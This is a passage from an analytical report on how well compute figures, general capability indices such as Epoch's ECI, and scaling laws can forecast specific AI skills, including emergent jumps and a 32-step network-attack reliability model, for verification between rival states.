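The forecaster's remaining error here is the residual scatter, which is the typical distance between models' actual skill and a curve fitted to predict that skill from general capability. Yi and Qwen differed by 15 points. Qwen-72B and its successor Qwen1.5-72B have the same size, listed compute and six-benchmark average (75.7%), but they scored 37% and 45% on HumanEval. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so that gap amounts to 13 problems and could be partly luck.

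The scatter is much larger when a developer deliberately specialises a model. Llama-13B averages 62.2% across six benchmarks, and CodeLlama-34B, which Meta trained further on code, averages 62.7%. But Llama-13B solved 16% of the HumanEval problems, while CodeLlama-34B solved 48%. CodeLlama-34B also used over six times as much compute, though its general average is only 0.5 percentage points higher.

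### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The benchmarks in that study are now too easy to separate the strongest models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a current attempt at a general score that stays usable as individual benchmarks become too easy. According to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index, it combines results from 41 benchmarks and determines their relative difficulty using models tested on more than one of them.

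The formula, which Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* sets out, uses the same S-shaped curve:

predicted score = σ(α_b [C_m − D_b])

C_m is now the model's capability, a single number, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope α_b determines how quickly the score rises around that point. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 155 should score σ(1), or 73%, and a model at 160 should score σ(2), or 88%.

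Epoch AI estimates the difficulties from benchmark scores. In the original version of the index, it chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together minimised the squared gap between predicted and observed scores. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It requires at least four benchmark results for each model. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI.

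Epoch AI has since replaced the squared-error search with a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each quantity. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the new model includes a noise level σ_b for each benchmark, and the standard deviation of scores around the expected score μ is

2σ_b √(μ(1 − μ))

The typical gap between a model's actual and expected scores equals σ_b when the expected score is 50%, and shrinks as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%. If σ_b is 0.10, models expected to score 50% would typically land within 10 points of that, and models expected to score 90% within 6 points. σ_b is close to a direct estimate of the residual scatter on each benchmark, though it also includes ordinary measurement error.

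A well-tested model's position on the scale is known fairly precisely. OpenAI's o1 has an index of 142.7 with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7, a range equal to less than three months of progress at the recent rate. The meaning of that position is less certain. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, argues that the distances between models come from the assumed curve, since other curves can fit the scores just as well and would space the models differently. Using one of those curves would not change the ranking, which is all someone needs to compare two existing models, but a forecaster who extends a trend line beyond every tested model depends on the spacing.

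### How much of a specialised score the index explains

Epoch AI calculated the rank correlation between the index and each individual benchmark. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.90, and the range was 0.46 to 0.96. If we treat these as ordinary correlations, their squares give the share of variation in a benchmark's scores that the index explains. At 0.90, the index explains 81% of the variation, but the remaining scatter is still 44% as wide as the original spread of scores. At 0.46, it explains 21% and the scatter is 89% as wide, so knowing a model's index barely narrows the estimate of its benchmark score.

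These figures probably make the index look more predictive than it is, because each benchmark is one of its inputs, which makes some correlation automatic. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was only 0.73. Epoch AI also warns that benchmarks covering many years of models tend to show higher correlations, because models far apart in time rank the same way on almost any benchmark.

The same effect is a problem for a government comparing rivals, because rivals at the frontier are likely to have similar general capability. Suppose that general capability has a standard deviation of 2 across a group of models, and that programming skill deviates from it with a standard deviation of 1. General capability then explains 80% of the variance in programming skill (4/5). Among frontier models, the standard deviation of general capability might be only 0.5. If the deviations in programming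 skill stay the same size, general capability explains 20% of the variance (0.25/1.25). A method can therefore predict well across 77 models of all sizes but do little to distinguish two leading developers.

The estimated share also depends on which tests researchers include. Ruan and colleagues cite Ilić (2023), who found a single factor that explained 85% of performance on two sets of language benchmarks, and Burnell and colleagues (2023), who needed three factors to explain 82% on another. The *ADELE technical blog* describes this disagreement as a sign that such studies don't meet the method's conditions, one of which is a set of tests broad enough to cover the relevant abilities.

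The share was lower on a newer and more varied set of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) applied principal component analysis to the index's own data, using benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half the variation. The second was only borderline distinguishable from noise, but models that scored high on it were good at agent tasks and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

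*Joining Epoch AI and linkpost* lists further Epoch analysis, which found that Claude models do better at software engineering and worse at mathematics than their general scores imply. The analysis used single-field versions of the index, for which Epoch keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from that field's benchmarks alone. If a model has a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160, its mathematics scores are what one would expect from a model with a general index of 160. On the invented benchmark above, that five-point gap is the difference between scoring 73% and 88%, and it equals about four months of progress at the recent rate.

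Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for why benchmark scores move together. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer that raises it improves all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but rise together because customers want models that do many things and developers pay for each improvement. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch takes the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the contingent world.

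The contingent world is much worse for forecasting a rival state's capabilities. The correlations come from companies that sell general-purpose models, and a military programme has no such customers. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may have a low index despite being very capable in its field. The problem is especially serious for network attacks, because the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and Epoch AI had to add 34 of them to build its cyber index.

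## What counts as an abrupt jump

Predicting a skill from a general score assumes that the skill improves as the score does. On some tasks, smaller models all score close to zero, and then a larger model does the task well. If unaided network attacks follow this pattern, the second state could know the general score of its rival's model exactly and still get no warning from weaker models. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether such jumps are real. Part of the disagreement arises because they use "emergent" to describe both how steeply a skill rises with compute and how well anyone can predict where it will rise.

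### Steep curves and uncertain ones

Suppose a model's success rate at some task is σ(20 × [log₁₀ C − 26]), where σ is the S-shaped curve from the last section and C is training compute. The rate climbs very abruptly, from 2% to 98% while compute rises only about 2.5-fold. But a forecaster who knows the formula can predict the result of the declared run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP almost perfectly, because the formula gives a success rate above 99.9%.

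Suppose the score on another task was 20% at 10²⁵ FLOP and rises by the same number of points with each tenfold increase in compute. If the forecaster knows only that this gain is between 2 and 20 points, the predicted score for the declared run could be anywhere from 23% to 54%. The forecast is poor even though the score doesn't jump abruptly.

Prediction is hardest when the curve is steep and its position is unknown. If the midpoint of the first curve could be anywhere between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, equally likely at every point on a logarithmic scale, the declared run has about a 70% chance of being past the midpoint, where the model usually succeeds, and a 30% chance of being below it, where the model usually fails. Measuring the slope more precisely would not change these odds.

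### The 2022 definition

The earlier definition of an emergent ability, including the claim that weaker models' scores don't predict it, comes from Wei, Tay and colleagues' *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They measured a model's strength by its training compute and number of parameters. On a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication with small numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 family scored near zero until about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute, and Google's LaMDA family until about 10²³ FLOP.

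Knowing the rival's efficiency could help with a fivefold difference of this kind, if someone had already seen the rise in another model family. Wei and colleagues warned that the point at which an ability emerges isn't fixed, since better training data might lower it.

Results on a test called Word in Context show the risk of assuming that flat performance will stay flat as training compute grows. GPT-3 did no better than chance at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the reason. PaLM, which had the same kind of architecture, later beat chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

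Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring was part of the explanation, because a test that credits only exactly right answers can hide steady progress. On six emergent tasks, they found that loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores stayed near random, but this didn't let them predict where the scores would rise. They also saw abrupt rises on classification tasks, where a model makes a single choice and can't be partly correct.

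### The scoring objection

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made scoring the main explanation for abrupt jumps. They separated sharpness from unpredictability and argued that a researcher's choice of metric can make an ability appear to have both.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* assumes that loss falls smoothly as models grow, so the probability of getting a token right rises smoothly. If an answer needs k correct tokens and errors are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is that probability raised to the power k. A model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right 50% of the time gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. At 80% per digit, it gets the whole answer right 33% of the time, and at 95%, 77%. Over the same three accuracies, the average number of wrong digits falls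 much more steadily, from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. For answers of four or five digits, exact accuracy jumped as the models got larger. When they instead counted the corrections each answer needed, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models beat chance on exact accuracy. Short tests can easily miss such low accuracy, because a model that is right 0.1% of the time has a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

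They then turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks whose creators had proposed a measure of abruptness:

emergence score = s × (highest score − lowest score) / √(median squared change between neighbouring sizes)

The factor s is 1 if the highest score comes from a larger model than the lowest, and −1 if it comes from a smaller one. Five models that score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, from smallest to largest, get an emergence score of 4, and five that score 1, 2, 1, 3 and 40 get about 25. The formula measures only how sharp the rise is, so a high value doesn't show that the rise was hard to predict.

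Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had identified by hand in BIG-Bench appeared under two all-or-nothing measures, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had jumped, using the Brier score, the squared distance between the model's stated probabilities and the truth, and the jumps disappeared. They also created jumps in image recognition, where nobody had reported any, by giving credit only when a network classified several images correctly in a row.

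Chance could account for some reported jumps as well. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 measures and about 10 model families, and a few of the roughly 88,000 combinations would look abrupt by luck. (The paper gives the total as about a million, which is more than the product of those numbers.)

Another part of the objection is that researchers tested too few model sizes. OpenAI offered four GPT-3 models for outside testing, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next. A skill that improves gradually between those two sizes looks like a jump on a graph.

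### The replies

Wei answered in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that exact scores often measure what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. He agreed that a smooth substitute measure would be very important if researchers could use it to predict the exact score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that they could. On one task, converting phonetic symbols to ordinary spelling, even the loss had a large kink.

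Wei agreed that the curve would probably look smooth if one could test enough models of intermediate sizes. But developers increase model size in big steps. PaLM, for example, came in versions of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. A forecaster who has only the models on the flat part of the curve still cannot tell when the rise will come. Wei drew a distinction between behaviours that one can predict from models with a thousandth of the compute and those that one can't predict even from models with half of it.

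Other researchers made similar points in Quanta Magazine's 2024 article *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* Tianshi Li of Northeastern University said the Stanford team had not explained how to predict when a measure would show abrupt improvement, so the abilities were still unpredictable in that sense. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic said some jumps remained even with continuous measures or one-step predictions.

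Schaeffer went further in public than in his paper. He told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that the mirage of emergent abilities exists only because of the choice of metric. In the paper, he and his colleagues wrote that some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and that nothing in it should be taken to mean that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

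### Measuring emergence against loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) defines emergence by pre-training loss instead of model size, so that an ability is emergent if models with lower loss have it and models with higher loss lack it. A state that has worked out its rival's loss from compute needs to know this relation between loss and ability.

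The researchers trained more than 30 models with the same architecture and tokenization on one mixture of text, four parts English to one part Chinese. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested saved versions about every 43 billion tokens. They trained another 28, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. The 12 tests covered factual questions, common sense, reading, pronouns, exams and mathematics word problems, in both languages.

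Models with the same loss got the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, the GSM8K set of school mathematics problems and its Chinese translation. On these, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then gradually improved. None of the 28 smaller runs continued long enough for the model to improve on these four tests.

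To test the scoring objection, Du and colleagues rescored the two exams using the probability that the model gave to the right answer. This probability also stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to 2.2. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but they argue that this isn't evidence of knowledge. On a four-option question, a model that puts all its confidence in a random option averages 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% gets 0.75 without knowing any more. The scores improved towards 0.75 before the loss reached 2.2 and fell below 0.75 only afterwards. This weakens the LaMDA result, because a model's Brier score can fall just because it has stopped being confidently wrong.

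Du and colleagues did not rescore the mathematics problems, where the k-token argument should matter most because a model must write out several correct steps. The exam results may instead reflect small models not having learned how to answer multiple-choice questions. Du and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation, since scores on a reading test with a similar format improved from the start. They attribute the difference to difficulty.

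The results support forecasting from loss more strongly than anything in the earlier sections, but they depend on the fixed text mixture, so the 2.2 figure cannot be applied to other developers. The experiment does not cover Developers A and B, whose training texts differ.

Even if the second state could estimate the loss threshold for its rival's text, the estimate would have to be very precise. On the corrected Hoffmann curve, an error of 0.016 in a threshold near the declared run's loss causes a fivefold error in the predicted compute at which the skill appears.

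### Identical runs with different skills

Du and colleagues found that models with equal loss were equally skilled, but Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found exceptions near the point where a skill appears. They trained the same model many times, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's starting values and the order of its training data.

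In one experiment, researchers trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful runs rose gradually. Someone who trained only one model of each size could therefore see either a smooth trend or a sudden jump, depending on the random seeds.

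Zhao and colleagues then checked whether all-or-nothing scoring had caused the split. They replaced exact accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the answer, and the two groups remained.

They found the same split in the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, then continued training it on news text with some MMLU questions mixed in. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When the questions made up 5% of the text, most runs scored near zero because they couldn't produce a valid multiple-choice answer. At 10% the runs split into two groups, and above 20% all 80 did at least about as well as guessing. The runs' pre-training losses formed a single smooth group at every mixture. A version with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded consistently at 10%.

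So near the threshold, compute, efficiency and loss may give only a probability that a model has a skill. The second state could correctly predict the average result of a hundred identical runs and still be wrong about the one its rival trained. Far above the threshold, nearly every run succeeds, so the randomness matters less. The experiments used small or partly reset models. Nobody has published a similar experiment at the scale of the declared run, which would cost far too much to repeat 80 times.

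*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when individual training runs learn a skill. It uses Pythia, a set of small open models with versions saved throughout training. The study covers five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had appeared earlier in the prompt. Some of the smaller models never learned it, and others learned it at very different times. At 160 million parameters and above, all ten runs at each size learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

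The probability a model gave to the right number stayed very small, then jumped between one saved version and the next. Probability is continuous, so scoring can't have produced this jump. The jump came when several attention heads, the parts of a model that select which earlier tokens to use, learned to select the right ones. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads into the version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability. Each of these "capabilities" was the ability to complete a single prompt, which is much narrower than any capability a government would put in a treaty.

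### Predicting a jump before it happens

Two studies from 2026 show that forecasters can predict a sharp rise by measuring something that changes earlier. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 tiny models with identical settings but different seeds until each learned to continue a repeated pattern. One attention head first had to learn to look at the previous token. Once this happened, Howe could predict when each run would gain the full ability, typically 975 training steps in advance, or about 15% of the run. Training loss was equally good at ranking the runs by when they gained the ability, but it gave only 50 steps of warning.

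Howe set the prediction rule in advance and tested it on new runs with different settings, where it was right in 10 out of 10 cases and then 9 out of 10. But when he made an artificial language in which looking at the previous token was useful for another reason, the rule gave false alarms in all ten runs that could not learn the ability. Adding a second signal removed the false alarms. The study is a preprint by one researcher about two-layer models, and its method requires someone to know which internal change comes first and to watch for it during training, neither of which is possible with a rival state's model.

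van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, come closer to the exact prediction that Wei asked for. They make a benchmark easier by giving models part of the solution, so that small models score above zero. They can show the first part of a worked answer, show the whole answer with some words hidden, or combine the model's predictions with those of a stronger model. They then fit one curve to all sizes and all levels of help:

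accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the logarithm of compute or model size, and H is the amount of help. L and A are the curve's lower and upper limits, F is the score of a model that can't do the task, and the three β values set the curve's slope and position. More help has a similar effect to more compute, so the results of small models with hints show what the curve looks like for large models without hints. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original benchmark.

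The researchers tried this with Delphi, a family of open models that differ only in scale. Without hints, the models scored almost nothing on GSM8K until training compute reached 10²² FLOP. The hinted curve, fitted only to models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, predicted the score of a model trained with 10²³ FLOP to within 3 percentage points of the actual 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models predicted a score 13 points too low. Across several model families and three mathematics and science benchmarks, the median error was 21 points for the ordinary curve and 4.3 for the hinted one.

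The declared run is 5,000 times larger than the largest Delphi model, and these benchmarks test single written answers. The researchers expect hints to work on long agent tasks but haven't shown that they do. Their main results also leave out families in which no model could do the task unaided, so the results provide limited evidence about false alarms. Most importantly, the method requires smaller models from the same family, which the second state would have to get from its rival.

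### A task with 32 steps

The calculation for five-digit answers also applies to a network attack, with steps in place of digits. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, the model has the same probability p of completing each one, and one failure ends the attempt. The probability of completing the whole attack is then p³².

| Success per step | Average steps before the first failure | End-to-end success | With one retry per step | At least one success in ten full attempts |
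|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.7 | 3.4% | 72.5% | 29.5% |
| 0.95 | 15.3 | 19.4% | 92.3% | 88.4% |
| 0.98 | 23.3 | 52.4% | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 27.2 | 72.5% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

Raising the per-step success rate p from 0.90 to 0.99 triples the average number of steps completed and makes end-to-end success 21 times as likely. That probability rises steeply with p, but anyone who knows p can calculate it exactly.

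Measuring p well enough is harder. If the true value is about 0.97, an evaluator needs roughly 1,100 single-step trials to estimate it to within 0.01, and the resulting range of 0.96 to 0.98 still allows an end-to-end success rate anywhere from 27% to 52%. Testing only complete attacks gives even less information. A model that fails ten full attempts in a row could, at 95% confidence, still have a per-step reliability of nearly 0.96. If it does, and the next model fails a quarter as often at each step, the next model will complete almost three-quarters of its attacks.

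The fourth column assumes the model notices a failed step and can retry it once with the same chance of success. One retry raises a step's reliability from 0.90 to 0.99, because both attempts fail only 1% of the time. The last column assumes the model can restart the whole attack without the defenders reacting. In practice, a failed step may alert the defenders or lock an account, which would make the next attempt harder.

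These figures assume that steps succeed or fail independently. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this is false for tokens, though it was a good enough approximation for their purposes, and it is probably false for attacks too. Suppose a model can always do 31 of the 32 steps and can never do the other one. Its average reliability per step is 97%, so the formula gives a 36% chance of success, but its actual chance is zero however many times it tries.

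Dependence between steps can also make the formula's estimate too low. If a model never fails on half of all networks and has a reliability of 0.80 on the others, its average reliability is 0.90 and the formula gives a 3.4% success rate, but the model actually breaks into half of the networks. Tests on realistic networks, which the section on cyber attack skills covers, can show how the steps depend on each other.

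### Who can use the smooth measure

The scoring objection is about how to measure a skill, but a completed attack does the same damage however smoothly the underlying reliability improved. Wei's point about arithmetic applies more strongly here, because the threshold in the opening case is end-to-end success and a treaty can't replace it with the average number of steps completed. Partial progress matters somewhat, since an attacker who gets into one machine may steal something from it, but the second state asked whether the model can reach the target.

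The objection does help an observer who can measure the smooth quantity. A developer, or an outside evaluator with access to the model, can score it on every step of an attack, notice that per-step reliability has risen from 0.90 to 0.95, and expect the next model to complete many more attacks.

The second state has only a compute figure and an efficiency multiplier, so it would have to predict p from those. When p is near 0.97, an error of 0.02 in either direction could put its forecast anywhere from 19% to 72%. The state could instead measure p on other developers' models and assume that p improves in the same way for the rival's models, but its forecast would then be subject to the residual scatter described in the last section.

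### Why skills might appear suddenly

Different explanations of sudden learning would require a forecaster to know different things. One explanation is that complex skills are combinations of simpler ones, an idea that *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) attributes to Arora and Goyal. The 32-step calculation is the simplest form of this idea, in which every component improves gradually but the whole improves abruptly.

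If an abrupt jump comes from combining several steps, weaker models should already be getting better at the separate steps, so a forecaster can work out roughly when the combination will succeed. Tasks that depend on the same weak component should also improve together. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this pattern with an athlete whose jumping height increases steadily while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. The same essay notes that people often can't break a complex task into simple, predictable parts until someone has solved it. So even an exact forecast of a model's loss may not reveal which tasks it can do that a model with a tenth of the compute can't.

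Michaud and colleagues (2023) proposed that models learn from text in discrete units, called quanta, each of which a model either has or lacks. Total loss falls smoothly because it averages over very many quanta, each of which changes it very little. As Schaeffer and colleagues describe the idea, a task may need several quanta, and larger models are more likely to have learned all of them. On this view, the separate steps of an attack can also appear suddenly, so partial credit for each step would not reveal a smooth trend.

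Some of the evidence from Baherwani and colleagues fits this picture. They trained a one-layer model on an artificial task in which it had to learn 16 separate rules, each linking one output to three inputs. The total loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped sharply. Each drop they examined came from the model learning one rule, and the order in which it learned the rules differed between random seeds. The drops are visible in the total loss with 16 rules, but they would blend into a smooth curve with very many.

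A third explanation is that small models lack the capacity for some skills. Wei and colleagues suggested that reasoning in sequential steps might require a number of layers at least proportional to the number of steps. In the addition experiments of Zhao and colleagues, models with one layer never handled the longer numbers, however wide they were. Some runs succeeded as soon as the models had enough layers, but most succeeded only when the models were larger still. If this holds generally, a skill is impossible below some minimum size, and above that size a model has some probability of learning it. That minimum would be useful to the second state, but it depends on the model's shape as well as its compute.

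Caballero and colleagues (2022) proposed that performance follows one power law up to a certain scale and a different one beyond it. This account of jumps is the least helpful to forecasters, because a curve fitted to models below the break gives no information about where the break is.

According to a 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others, so more than one explanation is probably right. For a given skill, an evaluator can distinguish some of these explanations by scoring weaker models on each step. If reliability is rising on every step, the combination theory applies and p³² gives a rough forecast. If weaker models score zero on one step however much they are tested, the forecaster doesn't know when that step will become possible, and until it does, progress on the other 31 has no effect on end-to-end success.

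## How large the errors of compute-based forecasts have been

In the most common test of a forecasting method, researchers train several small models with one recipe, fit a curve to the results, and use it to forecast the performance of a larger model trained the same way. They then compare the forecast with the larger model's actual performance. Because all the models share a recipe, the errors are close to those a state would still make if it knew its rival's efficiency exactly.

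Researchers report these errors in absolute or relative terms. If a model is forecast to answer 70% of questions correctly and it answers 74% correctly, the absolute error is 4 percentage points. The relative error is that gap divided by the true value, here 4/74, or about 5%. Some researchers calculate relative error from the share of wrong answers instead, which gives 4/26, or about 15%.

### Loss and averages over many tasks

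The best results are for loss. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three large text collections, called C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. Developers often train a small model on much more text than the compute-optimal amount, because small models are cheaper to run, and the researchers wanted a formula that covered this practice. They took the Hoffmann formula, assumed that its two exponents were equal, and rewrote it in terms of compute C and the number of training tokens per parameter, M:

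L = E + (aM^η + bM^(−η)) / C^η, with η = α/2

The constants a and b replace A and B. Changing M moves the whole curve up or down but does not change how fast loss falls with compute.

The researchers fitted this formula to five small models that together used 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. They then forecast the loss of two models that used about 300 times as much, one with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens and one with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion. Both forecasts were wrong by 0.7%.

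Near the declared run's loss, however, an error of 0.7% corresponds to a four- to sixfold difference in compute on the corrected Hoffmann curve.

To get from loss to test scores, Gadre and colleagues used a second formula for the share of wrong answers:

Err = ε − k × e^(−γL)

Here ε is the error rate of a very weak model, and k and γ determine how the rate falls as loss improves. The researchers needed a larger model to fit this formula well, so they added one with 1.4 billion parameters. The main model they forecast, with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on RedPajama, used 20 times as much compute as all the fitted models together. The forecast of its average error rate over 17 tasks had a relative error of 0.05%. The relative error was 0.14% for a model of the same size trained on C4, and 2.94% for one trained on RefinedWeb.

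The 0.05% figure depends heavily on the 1.4-billion-parameter model, and leaving that model out of the fit raised it to 10.64%. The target then used more than 200 times the compute of the fitted models, though the forecast of loss was still good over that gap in compute.

Forecasts for single tasks were far worse, even with the same models and method. The researchers report results on four tasks for each of the three training collections, and the twelve relative errors ranged from 2% to 82%, with a median of 17%. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, the relative error was 26% for the model trained on RedPajama and about 80% for the other two. If a model's true error rate were 30%, a relative error of 80% would mean a forecast of either 54% or 6%.

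The average probably had a smaller error because errors on individual tasks partly cancel, as on BIG-Bench Hard. If the errors on the 17 tasks were independent, averaging would reduce a typical 17% error to about 4%.

The 17 tasks were also a favourable sample, chosen from 46 because at least one model of 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance on them. This filter would have excluded a dangerous skill that small models lack completely. For models trained on C4, which is filtered for English, losses on programming code were often far from the forecast, although losses on German text were predictable.

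### Forecasting one task at a time

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to forecast performance on individual tasks. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on up to ten times the compute-optimal amount of text. The targets were two models from the open OLMo 2 family, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which used 31 and 75 times as much compute as the whole ladder.

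The researchers first fitted the Hoffmann formula to task loss, which measures how much probability a model gives the correct answers on one test, rather than ordinary text. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from task loss to accuracy, using about 1,400 saved versions of the ladder models. They added an imaginary model with zero loss and a perfect score to fix the top of the curve.

Across eight multiple-choice tasks, the forecasts missed by 3.8 points on average for the smaller target and 4.2 points for the larger. They were within 2 points for both targets on four of the tasks, including MMLU and HellaSwag. They were worst on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, with a relative error in accuracy of about 17% for both targets.

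The errors depended heavily on which loss was used, and no single loss was best. For the smaller target on ARC-Challenge, switching to ordinary loss on C4 text reduced the relative error from 17% to 1.4%. For the larger target on MMLU, the same change raised it from 0.7% to 5%. A forecaster can't tell which loss will work before the target exists. Tasks whose loss varied most between neighbouring saved versions of a small model also tended to have the largest forecast errors, with a correlation of 0.82, so this variation is a useful warning sign.

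Bhagia and colleagues also scored the tests in a format that suits small models, taking the possible answer with the lowest task loss as the model's answer. When models must instead read a list of options and give a letter, they don't show the ability until they have several billion parameters. Forecasting would have been much harder in that format, because almost every model in the ladder would have scored near chance.

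Researchers disagree about whether it helps to predict a model's loss first and then predict accuracy from the loss. When Bhagia and colleagues predicted accuracy directly from model size and amount of text, the average error was over 30 points. But *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports that direct forecasts extrapolate better, because errors compound in two-step forecasts. It found that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law in the training budget on several popular tests.

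Part of the disagreement may come from the models having different numbers of training tokens per parameter. The power law holds when that number is the same for every model. Bhagia's ladder models had 20 to 200 tokens per parameter, and the targets had roughly 380 and 570. A large model trained briefly and a small one trained for a long time can use the same total FLOP, so a state that learns only its rival's total wouldn't know which curve to use.

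How far a forecast extrapolates may matter less than whether the small models can do the task. When van Adrichem and colleagues added Delphi models with up to a tenth of the target model's compute to their ordinary curve for school mathematics, the forecast error fell only from 13 points to 12, because those models still scored close to zero.

### Why accuracy is harder to predict than loss

Loss on the correct answers improves steadily with scale, but accuracy often doesn't, even on simple multiple-choice tests. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced where predictability is lost by following each question separately across five families of open models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks.

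Suppose a question has four options. A small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02 and each wrong option 0.01, with the rest of the probability on text that isn't an option at all. Scoring then has three steps:

1. The scorer looks up the probability of the correct answer, which is 0.02.
2. It divides that by the total for all four options, 0.05, so the correct answer's share is 40%.
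3. It marks the model right if the correct answer has the largest share, which it has here.

A larger model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.06, three times the smaller model's. But it has also learned to give a plausible wrong option 0.08, and it gives the other two 0.005 each. The total is 0.15, so the correct answer's share is still 40%, but the plausible wrong option's share is 53% and the scorer marks the larger model wrong. The larger model has a lower loss on the correct answer than the smaller one, but its accuracy on the question is 0 instead of 1.

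To measure how common this problem is, the paper calculates the correlation between each question's score and training compute across the models in a family. On ARC-Challenge, its main example, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the probability of the correct answer. Only about 40% did when the score was the correct answer's share of the probability given to all the options. Scoring answers as right or wrong reduced the correlations further, and using the Brier score instead of accuracy did not restore them. The other benchmarks followed a similar pattern.

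A forecaster therefore has to predict the probability of each wrong option as well as the correct one. This is difficult because, among questions with the same probability on the correct answer, the probability on wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude. Averaging over questions doesn't necessarily remove the problem, because a shift of probability from one wrong option to another can change the answer or leave it unchanged, and the two cases don't cancel.

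The result doesn't transfer directly to network attacks, which have no list of four options. But an agent attacking a network also has to choose among possible commands, and it fails if it gives a plausible wrong command a higher probability than the right one. Even an exact forecast of the right command's probability would probably leave some doubt about whether the model would choose it.

### Tasks without a regular trend

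A forecaster also has to know that a task has a trend worth extending. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to all 46 tasks from the Gadre study. They called a task regular if scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, met this standard. They sorted the other 28 into five types:

- On inverse tasks, scores got worse as loss improved.
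- On nonmonotonic tasks, scores changed direction, for example by rising and then falling.
- On noisy tasks, scores improved but were widely scattered.
- On trendless tasks, scores had no clear relation to loss.
- On breakthrough tasks, scores stayed flat and then rose steeply.

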